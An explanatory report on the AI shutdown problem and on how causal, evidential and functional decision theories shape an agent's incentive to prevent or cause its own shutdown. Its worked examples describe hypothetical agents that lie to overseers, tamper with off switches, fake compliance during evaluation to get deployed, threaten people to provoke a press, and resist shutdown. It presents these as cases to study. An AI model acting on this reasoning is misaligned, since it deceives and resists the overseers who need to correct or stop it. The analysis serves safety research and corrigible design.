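# How causal, evidential and other decision theories change off-switch incentives

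## The off-switch problem and the decision theories applied to it

The off-switch problem, also called the shutdown problem, is the problem of designing an artificial agent that lets people turn it off. An agent here is a system that chooses actions according to how well they serve some goal. Most goals take time, so an agent that is turned off early usually achieves less, and a capable agent may have reason to keep itself running. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists several ways it could do so: disable the shutdown code, physically block the button, manipulate the people who would press it, or build new agents that have no button. An agent that would gain more from shutdown than from carrying on has reason to bring the shutdown about, and if it can't reach the button, it may deliberately cause harm until somebody presses it.

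Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims, matters here because an agent's off-switch incentives do not depend on its goal alone. Two agents with the same goal and beliefs can treat the same off switch differently if one evaluates actions by what they cause and the other by what they are evidence of.

In what follows, the *overseer* is the human or humans entitled to shut the agent down. A *press* occurs when someone or something activates the overseer's shutdown button, or when the overseer's shutdown request goes through. *Normal utility*, U_N, is what the agent should maximise if there is no press, and *shutdown utility*, U_S, is what it should maximise after one. A *subagent* is another system that the agent builds or starts, which may or may not obey the button.

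### Where the problem comes from

The argument goes back to *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In its shortest version, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016), a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on because it plays no chess while it is off. The argument doesn't require the robot to wish to survive. *Utility indifference*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, makes the same point with an agent that produces paperclips, then shows why the obvious fix fails. Suppose the programmers add a function that suspends the agent when someone presses a button. If the agent can rewrite its own code and trace the function's effect on the number of future paperclips, it has reason to delete the function. The programmers need a goal under which the agent would choose to keep the function.

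In *Utility indifference*, the first proposal for such a goal, Armstrong (2010) describes a person in a room with a finger on a detonator. He observes that a clever agent that would lose by the explosion only has to gain control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. He suggests adjusting the agent's utility function so that it values the explosion and its absence equally. The agent would then gain nothing by seizing the detonator, which would only add a step that might go wrong. The method is attractive because designers need access to the utility function but do not have to understand it.

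Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general form of Omohundro's argument "instrumental convergence". Some intermediate aims, including self-preservation, help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom added that software can copy itself and move between machines, so the survival of its goal may matter far more to such an agent than the survival of one running instance. The agent might therefore accept having one machine switched off but still resist any change to its goal.

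The common claim that an agent has reason to avoid shutdown "whatever its goal" is too strong. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, and that some of them, such as respect for human preferences, can weigh against staying on. Survival may help with one goal without helping with the whole set, so showing that it helps overall requires saying what the goals are and how the agent weighs them. The objection seems right, but it doesn't apply to the chess robot, which has only one goal. For more complicated agents, the incentive has to be calculated for each design.

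### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues introduced the term *corrigibility* for a property they hoped to build into agents. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by its overseer, without manipulating them. Their definition has four parts.

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive the programmers.
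3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as the shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself. Any new agent that it builds must therefore be corrigible too.

A designer could try to stop an agent from lying or blocking the shutdown button by penalizing both, but Soares and colleagues rejected this approach. An agent that benefits from its programmers' false beliefs, but is penalized for "deception", has reason to search for ways of producing those beliefs that the definition of deception doesn't cover. The search itself is a flaw, even if it finds nothing. They compared using penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

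The philosopher Elliott Thornley works with a narrower target, in which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a press because an agent whose actions are leading to catastrophe might be right to encourage its own shutdown. That argument has some merit, but an agent could get the button pressed by reporting a real fault or by staging one, so a designer who lifts the ban needs a way to tell the two apart.

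### Expected utility, policies, causal graphs

The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability if the agent performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose a pass is worth 10, studying costs 2 in effort, and the chance of a pass is 90% with study and 40% without. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and not studying has 0.4 × 10 = 4. The student would be wrong to argue that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, because studying changes his chance of passing.

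A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does after each possible observation. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door of a concert and later works behind the bar. "Give a wristband to anyone who looks old enough, then serve anyone who wears one" is a policy, and roughly the one its owners had in mind. The robot gains a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing a wristband and loses a point for each drink it serves to anyone else. It also loses a point each time it asks for ID. Humans spot-check one in a hundred of the attendees whose ID the robot has not checked, and it loses a point for each wrong wristband decision they find. Giving a wristband to a young-looking attendee is therefore worth about 0.99 points to the robot, while withholding it is worth nothing, so the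 robot gives wristbands to everybody. Its reward depends on an event that it can bring about, and a press of the off-switch is often such an event.

A *causal graph* draws variables as nodes and direct causal influences as arrows. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) uses the same example throughout, a genetic lesion that makes people more prone to smoke and also raises their risk of cancer. The graph has arrows from lesion to smoking and from lesion to cancer. A third arrow runs from smoking to cancer, because smoking may also cause cancer itself. Smoking and cancer each have an arrow to utility. The graph shows how smokers could have more cancer than non-smokers even if smoking were harmless, since the lesion would make both more likely.

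*Conditioning* on a variable means learning its value and revising every related belief. *Intervening* means setting the variable to that value from outside, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(X = x). An intervention removes the arrows into X in the causal graph and changes only what lies downstream of X. Fusco illustrates the difference with a watch in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. If someone who doesn't know how rich she is learns that she owns a Rolex rather than a Timex, she has good evidence that she is rich. If she buys a Rolex, she becomes poorer by the price of the watch.

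### Three theories and Newcomb's problem

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, which it computes by intervening on the act. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), it chooses the act that would be the best news, which it computes by conditioning on the act. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a third theory of the same name (FDT), under which the agent chooses the decision rule that does best if every instance and every prediction of the agent follows it.

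All three theories recommend the same act when acts correlate only with their own effects. They diverge when an act also correlates with something else in the world. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both.

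| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent takes one box. Given that it takes one box, the opaque box is 99% likely to contain $1,000,000, so the expected payoff is $990,000. Given that it takes both, the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000.

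A CDT agent takes both boxes because the predictor has already acted and the second box adds $1,000 in either column. The lazy student argued the same way, although the student's choice affected the exam and the agent's choice cannot affect what is in the boxes.

An FDT agent takes one box because it treats the prediction as another run of its own decision function, not because of the choice's news value. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which cannot give different answers to the same sum if both work.

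EDT and FDT agree here, but they differ on the smoking graph without the arrow from smoking to cancer. A standard EDT agent still abstains, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, though some refinements of EDT avoid this result. CDT and FDT agents smoke. FDT treats the lesion differently from the predictor because the lesion contains no model of what the agent will decide.

Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than half a century, and Sjölander reports that they have not reached consensus. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up rich. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a rational agent who faces it is merely unlucky. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) describe an epistemic difficulty with FDT in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Nobody can yet say, even in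 principle, how an agent would learn from observation and experiment what would follow if its decision function gave a different output.

Someone assessing an off switch needs to know which theory the agent follows, whether or not it is the right one, and so can leave this dispute open. Newcomb's problem is also less remote for machines than for people because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, others can copy or inspect an AI system's source code or weights. An overseer who runs a copy of the agent in a trial, and uses the result to decide whether to press the button on the original, is in much the same position as Newcomb's predictor.

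### The act and the press

Causal or evidential reasoning can enter a shutdown design in two places. The first is how the agent evaluates its own act, which is where the theories differ on Newcomb's problem. The second is the designer's utility function, which has to assign a value to the case where the off-switch is pressed and to the case where it isn't. The designer can get these values by conditioning on the press or by intervening on it. The two choices are independent, so an agent can reason causally about its act while its utility function treats the press evidentially.

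An example from Arbital shows what goes wrong with that combination. Suppose a designer, hoping to make the agent ignore the odds of a press, fixes the weights in advance at 75% on expected U_N given no press and 25% on expected U_S given a press, whatever the agent does. The agent buys a lottery ticket and arranges for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. It knows that this arrangement doesn't affect the draw. But the arrangement causes a press in every losing case, so the U_N term, which averages only over cases without a press, now includes only cases in which the ticket wins. Because the weight on that term is fixed at 75%, the agent behaves as though the ticket had a 75% chance of winning the jackpot.

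This is *managing the news*, or acting so that bad outcomes coincide with a press as if that made the outcomes less likely. Soares and colleagues found the same fault in a more careful scheme, *utility indifference*, which corrects the utility function so that expected utility given a press equals expected utility given no press. In their model the probability of a press is a function of the agent's act, which a causal decision theorist can accept, and conditioning enters only through the correction. They likened the resulting behaviour to EDT, which the philosopher David Lewis had accused of "an irrational policy of managing the news".

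Replacing an EDT agent with a CDT agent therefore will not fix the fault. The lottery agent made no causal mistake about its act, so the repair has to go into the utility function. Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning about the press might supply it, and Arbital credits Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor with a proposal of this sort, which values the two branches under do(press) and do(no press). Under do(no press), the ticket's odds don't change, so the agent gains nothing by rigging the button. This report uses *causal indifference* for any objective that scores policies this way, so that influence on the press does not count. Causal indifference may have drawbacks, since such an agent ignores real correlations between the press and the rest of the world. The opposite mixture is also possible, in which an agent has an objective built on do(press) but still picks its acts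 for their news value. Calling a design "causal" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the word applies to the act or to the press.

To evaluate a particular design, the analyst first models the decision, specifying what the agent can do before a press, what the overseer responds to, and the values of U_N and U_S in each case. The analyst then calculates the agent's gain from preventing, causing or allowing the press under the decision theory it follows, or under each of the three if nobody knows which it follows. The next step is to draw the same model as a *causal influence diagram*, a causal graph with marked decision and utility nodes. Even when the numbers are missing, the diagram can reveal an *instrumental control incentive*, meaning a reason to influence a variable because doing so raises utility. It is sensible to choose a remedy only after these steps, because a remedy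 for the wrong incentive can create a new one, as the lottery agent shows. The last step is to test the trained system, which is necessary however careful the earlier steps were, because training may produce an agent whose goals or way of choosing differ from those in the model.

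## Writing down the shutdown decision and finding the default incentive

### A three-step model

Soares and colleagues used a three-step model. The agent first chooses an act from a finite list. The overseer then either presses the button or leaves it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent chooses a second act, which may be to shut down. The analyst supplies the probability of a press after each first act and a utility function U that assigns a value to every combination of first act, observation and second act.

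The analyst solves the model backwards. At the last step, the agent picks the act that maximises U, given what it has done and seen. At the first step, it picks the act with the highest expected U, given what it will do later. Any incentive to interfere with the button appears at this step. The three decision theories agree here if the agent's act is linked to a button press only through its effect on the overseer.

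Soares and colleagues wanted a U with five properties.

1. It gives the agent reason to shut down after a press.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or cause a press in some other way.
4. It gives the agent reason to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it makes the agent maximise U_N.

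The obvious candidate is a U that equals U_N if there is no press and U_S if there is one. In the simplest version, U_S equals c if the agent shuts down after a press and some smaller number if it doesn't. This secures the first property whatever the two numbers are. An agent that can get 4 for shutting down and 3 for carrying on will shut down just as reliably as one that can get 1,000 and 3. The size of c matters only at the first step, where the agent compares it with what it can get under U_N. The simplest version doesn't secure the fourth property, because the agent gets c for switching itself off even if it has left a subagent running. To prevent this, U_S has to depend on the first act as well.

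### Setting the payoff too low or too high

Let v be the value of the no-press case if the agent leaves the overseer alone, and p the chance of a press. Suppose the agent could instead lie to the overseer. Lying lowers the chance of a press by d, but it takes effort away from the task and so reduces the value of the no-press case by k.

- Leaving the overseer alone is worth (1 − p)v + pc.
- Lying is worth (1 − p + d)(v − k) + (p − d)c.

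Subtracting the first line from the second gives the gain from lying:

d(v − k − c) − (1 − p)k

The first term is the agent's gain in the cases where the lie averts a press. The second is the cost of the lie in the cases where nobody would have pressed anyway. The total is positive whenever

c < v − k − (1 − p)k/d

Nothing on the right depends on c, so a low enough c always makes the lie worthwhile. This is Theorem 1 of Soares and colleagues. Their Theorem 2 is the mirror image. If the agent can provoke a press, raising its chance by d at the same cost k, the gain is d(c − v + k) − (1 − p)k, which is positive whenever

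c > v − k + (1 − p)k/d

For example, let the no-press case be worth 10 and the default chance of a press be 0.5. A lie or a provocation subtracts 1 from the payoff. The lie lowers the chance of a press to 0.1, and the provocation raises it to 0.9.

| Value of a press (c) | Leave the overseer alone | Lie | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | **14.4** |

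With these numbers, the agent does best to lie if a press is worth less than 7.75, to provoke the overseer if it is worth more than 10.25, and to leave the overseer alone if it is worth something in between. This safe range shrinks as the agent loses less utility by manipulating the overseer. If lying and provoking each reduce its utility by only 0.1, the range is 9.775 to 10.025, so the designer of an agent that can easily influence people has to set c almost exactly equal to v. A penalty for lying widens the range but doesn't remove the threshold below which the agent lies. If lying reduces its utility by 5, the agent no longer lies when a press is worth 4, but it does when a press is worth −2, because lying then has an expected utility of 4.3, compared with 4 for leaving the overseer alone.

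An act can lower the chance of a press without being manipulative. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible, which reassures the programmers. The formula doesn't distinguish this act from the lie. A positive result therefore means that the agent gains by influencing the press, but the analyst still has to check how it would do so.

In the example, a designer could set c to 10, the highest U_N the agent can get without a press. But the designer may not know that figure when building the agent, and it will change while the agent runs. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that wins the lottery. If the win raises v from 10 to 20 while c stays at 10, the agent gets 18.1 from lying and 15 from leaving the overseer alone. If a loss lowers v to 5, it gets 9.4 from provoking a press and 7.5 from leaving the overseer alone. No constant c removes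 the incentive to interfere in both cases, so the indifference methods recalculate the payoff as the agent's prospects change.

A designer can also set c without noticing. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns to maximise a stream of rewards, receives no more rewards once it is off, so shutdown is in effect worth zero. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative. Adding the same constant to every reward usually leaves behaviour unchanged, but subtracting 1 from rewards that range from 0 to 1 reverses this agent's behaviour, because the value of being off stays at zero.

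### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues assumed that the agent maximises expected utility, so a designer might hope to avoid their result by building a different kind of agent. Thornley (2024) proved three theorems from weaker conditions in *The shutdown problem*, which makes that harder to do.

| Condition | What it requires | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer | 1, 2, 3 |
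| Transitivity | If the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Completeness | The agent can rank any two prospects, if only as equal | 2, 3 |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its next choice and uses the prediction to evaluate its present one | 1 |
| Better chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X rather than Y | 1 |
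| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | The agent does not care in itself whether it tried to manipulate the button | 1 |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to the agent | 1 |
| Pareto indifference | Two histories are equally good if they have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown | 3 |
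| Patience | The agent will give up some utility now for enough utility later | 3 |

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These acts affect only the chance of a press. The agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects after one, and will reliably try to cause it if its preference is the opposite. By backward induction, the agent treats each act as a gamble between the two outcomes. Because it doesn't care about the manipulation itself, the gambles differ only in their odds, so it chooses the one most likely to lead to the outcome it prefers.

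An agent with no preference between the two outcomes would escape this result, but the Second Theorem implies that such agents are rare. If an agent that meets the theorem's conditions has no preference between X and Y, any improvement to X makes it prefer X, and any worsening of X makes it prefer Y. Thornley's example is an agent that can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts within each length. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, the agent can lack a preference in at most six. Thornley (2025) calls this kind of balance a knife edge in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*.

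The Third Theorem addresses the hope that manipulation will take too much time and energy to be worthwhile for an agent. In Thornley's example, an agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first would give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would deprive it of the 101. More patient agents will give up more. Patience also makes an agent useful, so a designer can't reduce it much without losing much of the agent's value.

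An agent that is certain to leave the button alone must violate at least one of the conditions, so Thornley uses them as a checklist. He found none that a useful agent could clearly violate with the desired effect. For example, an agent without backward induction couldn't think even one step ahead. Armstrong's indifference correction violates option set independence, and Thornley's later design violates completeness.

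The most natural condition to drop is indifference to attempted button manipulation, which would mean training the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley worries that the agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, such as blocking access to the button, and still find others, such as building a decoy button. Another worry is that the aversion might hold throughout training but fail when the agent meets an unusually large opportunity.

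### Thorstad's objection

In June 2026 Thorstad accepted Thornley's proofs but denied that they show how hard it is to design agents that people could shut down before a catastrophe. His argument relies on *conditional preferences*, which an agent has given that something has happened. For example, his dog prefers eating something disgusting to not eating it, but prefers to drop it given that Thorstad has told him to. Thornley's First Theorem describes what an agent does when nobody has asked it to shut down, but the safety question is what it does once somebody has.

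Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step in which a human may request shutdown. A request can change the agent's behaviour in two ways. First, it is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and a press is worth 4. If a request convinces the agent that carrying on has a 10% chance of ending in a disaster worth −100, the value of carrying on falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, so the agent now prefers the press. The First Theorem still holds, but now implies that the agent will try to cause a press. Second, an agent that respects human preferences will care whether it obeyed or evaded a request, so it will violate indifference to attempted button manipulation.

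The first effect depends on the agent's goal. A paperclip maker can learn from a shutdown request that people dislike what it is doing, but this lowers the value of continuing only if what they dislike is also bad for paperclips. Thorstad agrees that agents with little concern for people would not respond as he describes. He objects that nobody has shown future agents will be so unconcerned, and that this doesn't follow from the difficulty of making agents that always do what we want. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him.

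No direct reply seems to have appeared, although Thornley's earlier doubts about trained aversions answer part of the objection. Thornley added in 2025 that what counts as resisting shutdown depends on human preferences. An agent is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user. Designers may find it hard to teach an agent such a complicated distinction, or to check that the agent has learned it. This difficulty is a reason not to rely on the conditional preference, but it doesn't show that training would fail to produce that preference.

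The agent in the three-step model already has a conditional preference of this kind, since it prefers to shut down after a press. But when c is 4, it lies beforehand to avoid the press. Similarly, a dog that drops food when told to still has reason to eat it out of sight. A preference for obeying requests is not enough. The agent must also want to hear them, either because it values the information or because it considers dodging a request disrespectful.

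In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had already proposed a formal remedy close to Thorstad's idea. They rederived Thornley's results for the case where the value of the shutdown instruction and the value of the task are added together. They then made the preference for shutdown depend on what the human says, and gave a shutdown instruction *lexical priority*, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. They warn that this preference would be hard for an agent to learn from data about human choices. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law paper that still relies on Thornley's theorems, adds that the remedy works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope with the move to a safe state.

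Thorstad also criticises a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár about what agents learn in training. They consider an agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or move to other states, including one it can return to indefinitely. If the agent discounts the future only slightly, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the recurring state turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. If training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data, the agent is therefore at least as likely to avoid shutdown as to accept it, and acceptance becomes less likely with more recurring states. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because trained systems generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. This seems a strong objection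 to the probabilities, though he allows that training may contain too few shutdown requests to generalise from.

### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson deliberately use the high setting in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). They propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down, in an environment that prevents this until the agent has done useful work. For example, designers who fear hacking can lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code, and offer access in exchange for completed tasks. An agent that can't break the code has to work for access. If it learns to break the code, it opens the safe and switches itself off, so the goal acts as a tripwire for the dangerous ability. Shutdown is also easier to define than human flourishing. And an agent that has shut down can't keep checking that it succeeded, whereas one told to make a thousand paperclips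 might recount them forever.

This agent poses an extreme form of the risk in Theorem 2. It values only shutdown, so the cost k disappears and it takes whichever route is most likely to get it shut down. If finishing its task gives a 0.90 probability of shutdown and threatening people gives 0.95, it threatens people. The threat works because overseers sensibly switch off dangerous machines.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that this failure is safe because it leaves the agent off and the designers free to change the environment. The designers could, for example, respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, which first cuts the agent's computing power until it can do almost nothing, so that honest work becomes the better option for the agent. This reply is convincing for their own example, an agent that produces disturbing pictures instead of cute ones, but much weaker if the first provocation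 does irreversible harm. Goldstein and Robinson also expect such an agent to build safe subagents, for the same reasons humans would want to, but an agent that will soon be off has little stake in what its subagents do afterwards.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, keeps a useful task as a secondary goal, for the agent to pursue if it can't shut itself down. He places the agent inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, with the button between them. The inner one is just weak enough that any worrying ability would let the agent out to the button. He sketches a proof that developers who work this way will never create a dangerous system, given four assumptions:

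- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That system escapes and presses the button at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. The third can fail even if the agent has the right goals, because a system trained to complete every objective might postpone shutdown until it finishes the secondary task.

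Conitzer points out that a shutdown-seeking agent may be one of many in similar positions. Under evidential or functional decision theory, it might help the others shut down before shutting down itself, because its choice to help is evidence that similar agents will help it. Causal decision theory gives it no such reason, because helping them does not cause its own shutdown.

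## Working out what causal, evidential and functional agents do

In the three-step model, the agent influences whether the overseer presses the off switch only through how its act affects the overseer. But an overseer may also respond to what it expects the agent to do, perhaps after reading the agent's weights, testing a copy or studying earlier versions. The agent's act is then evidence about the press even if it doesn't cause it, and the three decision theories can give different answers.

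### Three formulas

MacDermott and colleagues express each theory as a way of computing expected utility. In their notation, U is the agent's utility, D is its decision, and Obs is what it observes before deciding. D̃ is its *decision rule*, which fixes what it will do after each possible observation. If the agent makes only one decision, this rule is its whole policy.

- An EDT agent maximises E[U | D = d, Obs = obs].
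- A CDT agent maximises E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs].
- An FDT agent maximises E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)].

EDT and CDT agents update on what they have observed and then compare acts. An FDT agent compares rules without updating on its observations, which MacDermott and colleagues call *updatelessness*. It therefore judges each rule by what would happen after every observation it might have made, including those it knows it didn't make.

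The do() in the FDT formula has a wider meaning than the one in the CDT formula. A CDT agent treats an intervention as a physical change to one machine, while an FDT agent treats it as a change to the function that the machine computes, which also changes the output of every copy that computes the same function.

An analyst can estimate the EDT quantity by recording what similar agents did in the same situation and how they fared. Estimating the CDT quantity requires an experiment that assigns acts to agents at random, using an outside source of randomness that no predictor could have foreseen. Nobody has an equivalent method for FDT, which matters for the objections below.

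### Mechanised causal graphs

A *mechanised causal graph* adds a second node for each variable in a causal graph. This node is the variable's mechanism, which sets the variable's probabilities given its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, and the mechanism of a forecast is the overseer's forecasting method.

Suppose an overseer forecasts the agent's behaviour and shuts it down or not accordingly. The graph has arrows from the forecast to the shutdown, and from both the shutdown and the agent's act to utility. The agent's rule has an arrow to its act. It also has an arrow to the forecasting mechanism, because an accurate forecast depends on what the rule is. The three theories then correspond to three operations on one graph:

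- Conditioning on the act gives the EDT agent evidence about its rule, and so about the forecast and the shutdown.
- Intervening on the act cuts the arrow from rule to act, so the CDT agent's choice tells it nothing about the forecast.
- Intervening on the rule changes both the act and the forecast, and the FDT agent counts both effects.

The forecast has to depend on the agent's rule, not on its act. Otherwise, an agent that learns the forecast before it acts could do the opposite, and no forecast could be accurate. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do after one particular observation. For an off switch, the predictor would forecast what the agent would do if it saw the switch being pressed.

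*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses the same kind of graph for several agents at once. It adds an arrow to an agent's decision rule from any mechanism that affects which rule is the agent's best response. An arrow from the overseer's forecasting method would mean that the agent's best rule depends on how the overseer forecasts. MacDermott and colleagues hoped that these graphs would extend existing incentive analysis from CDT agents to agents that follow other theories.

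### When the theories agree

Before choosing a formula, the analyst should check whether anything relevant to shutdown has already responded to the agent's disposition, or will respond to it other than through the agent's act. If nothing has or will, the three formulas give the same value, as Yudkowsky and Soares show, and the CDT calculation is enough. This is the case for the lying agent in the previous section.

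If something does respond in that way, the theories can lead to different choices. The examples below apply the published formulas to invented payoffs.

### A shutdown scheduled in advance

An overseer forecasts whether an agent will tamper with its off switch, and is right 90% of the time. If the overseer expects tampering, it schedules a shutdown that the agent can't avoid, and it does this before the agent acts. Finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent. Tampering adds 1 whether or not a shutdown is coming, because it frees some computing power straight away.

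Let s be the CDT agent's probability that the overseer has already scheduled a shutdown. Leaving the switch alone is worth 10(1 − s) and tampering is worth 10(1 − s) + 1, so the agent tampers whatever s is.

The EDT agent treats leaving the switch alone as evidence that no shutdown is coming, so it values that action at 0.9 × 10 = 9. It values tampering at 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 2. The FDT agent calculates the same values by intervening on its decision rule. Both agents therefore leave the switch alone.

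This is Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes. The forecast doesn't have to be very good to deter the EDT and FDT agents. If its accuracy is *a*, leaving the switch alone is worth 10*a* and tampering is worth 10(1 − *a*) + 1, so they leave it alone whenever *a* is above 0.55. If tampering added 5 instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.75. A more accurate forecast makes a CDT agent that tampers more likely to be shut down, but it doesn't deter the agent. The overseer can deter it only by responding to the tampering itself. If the overseer schedules the shutdown afterwards, and judges correctly 90% of the time whether the agent tampered, the CDT agent also compares 9 for leaving the switch alone with 2 for tampering.

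The EDT result is less secure than the arithmetic suggests, because an agent that knows its own motives well may know before it acts whether it is the kind of agent that tampers. The act then gives it no further evidence about the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares note that refinements of EDT by Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey can lead to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and agents built on those refinements would tamper here. Another problem arises if an EDT agent is already certain it will tamper, because it then gives leaving the switch alone probability zero and can't condition on it.

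### Deployment only for agents that would comply

Now suppose an overseer deploys an agent only if it predicts that the agent would comply with a later press of the off button, and its predictions are right 99% of the time. Deployment is worth 10 to the agent, and resisting the press adds 4. The overseer has deployed the agent and now presses the button.

The CDT and EDT agents both know that the overseer deployed them. Complying is worth 10 and resisting 14, so they resist. The FDT agent compares the expected values of rules from before the overseer decides whether to deploy it. A rule of complying gets it deployed 99% of the time and is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. A rule of resisting gets it deployed only by mistake, 1% of the time, and is worth 0.01 × 14 = 0.14. The FDT agent therefore complies, although it knows that resisting would now gain it 4 more than complying.

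The hitchhiker in a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit is in the same position. A driver will rescue him from the desert only if she believes his promise to pay her $1,000 in town, and she detects lies with 99% accuracy. CDT and EDT agents would not pay once they were safe, so she usually leaves them behind. Likewise, this overseer rejects most of the CDT and EDT agents before they can resist, and the danger comes from the 1% that get through.

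The FDT agent complies only because deployment depends on a prediction of what it would do after the off switch is pressed. If those predictions were right less than about 58% of the time, it would resist too. An agent that can fake compliance during evaluation has a third option, with an expected value of 14 times its chance of being deployed. Faking beats honest compliance if that chance is above 71%, so the overseer has to catch at least 29% of fakers to remove the incentive. If resisting added 90 instead of 4, the overseer would have to catch more than 90% of them.

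*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* models an overseer with similar tools. A "principal" can't restrict the agent's options or punish it, but can simulate a task like the real one and decide from the result whether to deploy the agent. An agent that recognises the simulation can behave well there and resist later. But if the agent can't tell the simulation from the real task, even a CDT agent may comply, provided it cares what the deployed instance achieves. Let q be the probability it assigns to the current press being part of a test. In a test, complying raises the chance of deployment from 1% to 99%, which is worth at least 9.8. In deployment, complying loses 4. The agent complies if 9.8q is greater than 4(1 − q), which means q is above about 0.29.

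### A press only when the overseer expects compliance

An overseer that fears a failed shutdown attempt may press the off switch only when it expects the agent to comply. Suppose the overseer's predictions are again right 99% of the time. Continuing to run is worth 10 to the agent, complying with a press is worth 0, and fighting one is worth −5.

After a press, the CDT and EDT agents compare 0 with −5 and comply. The FDT agent again compares rules:

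- Complying brings a press 99% of the time, so it is worth 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1.
- Resisting prevents a press 99% of the time, so it is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−5) = 9.85.

The FDT agent adopts resistance. If the overseer presses by mistake, the agent fights, even though it does worse by fighting than by complying.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmail problem with this structure. A blackmailer has a program that, once running, will publish a damaging secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay once the program is running, which makes them good targets. An FDT agent refuses, so the blackmailer seldom targets it. If she wrongly targets a refuser 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average, while a policy of paying loses $1,000. The FDT agent pays if the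 error rate is above 0.1%.

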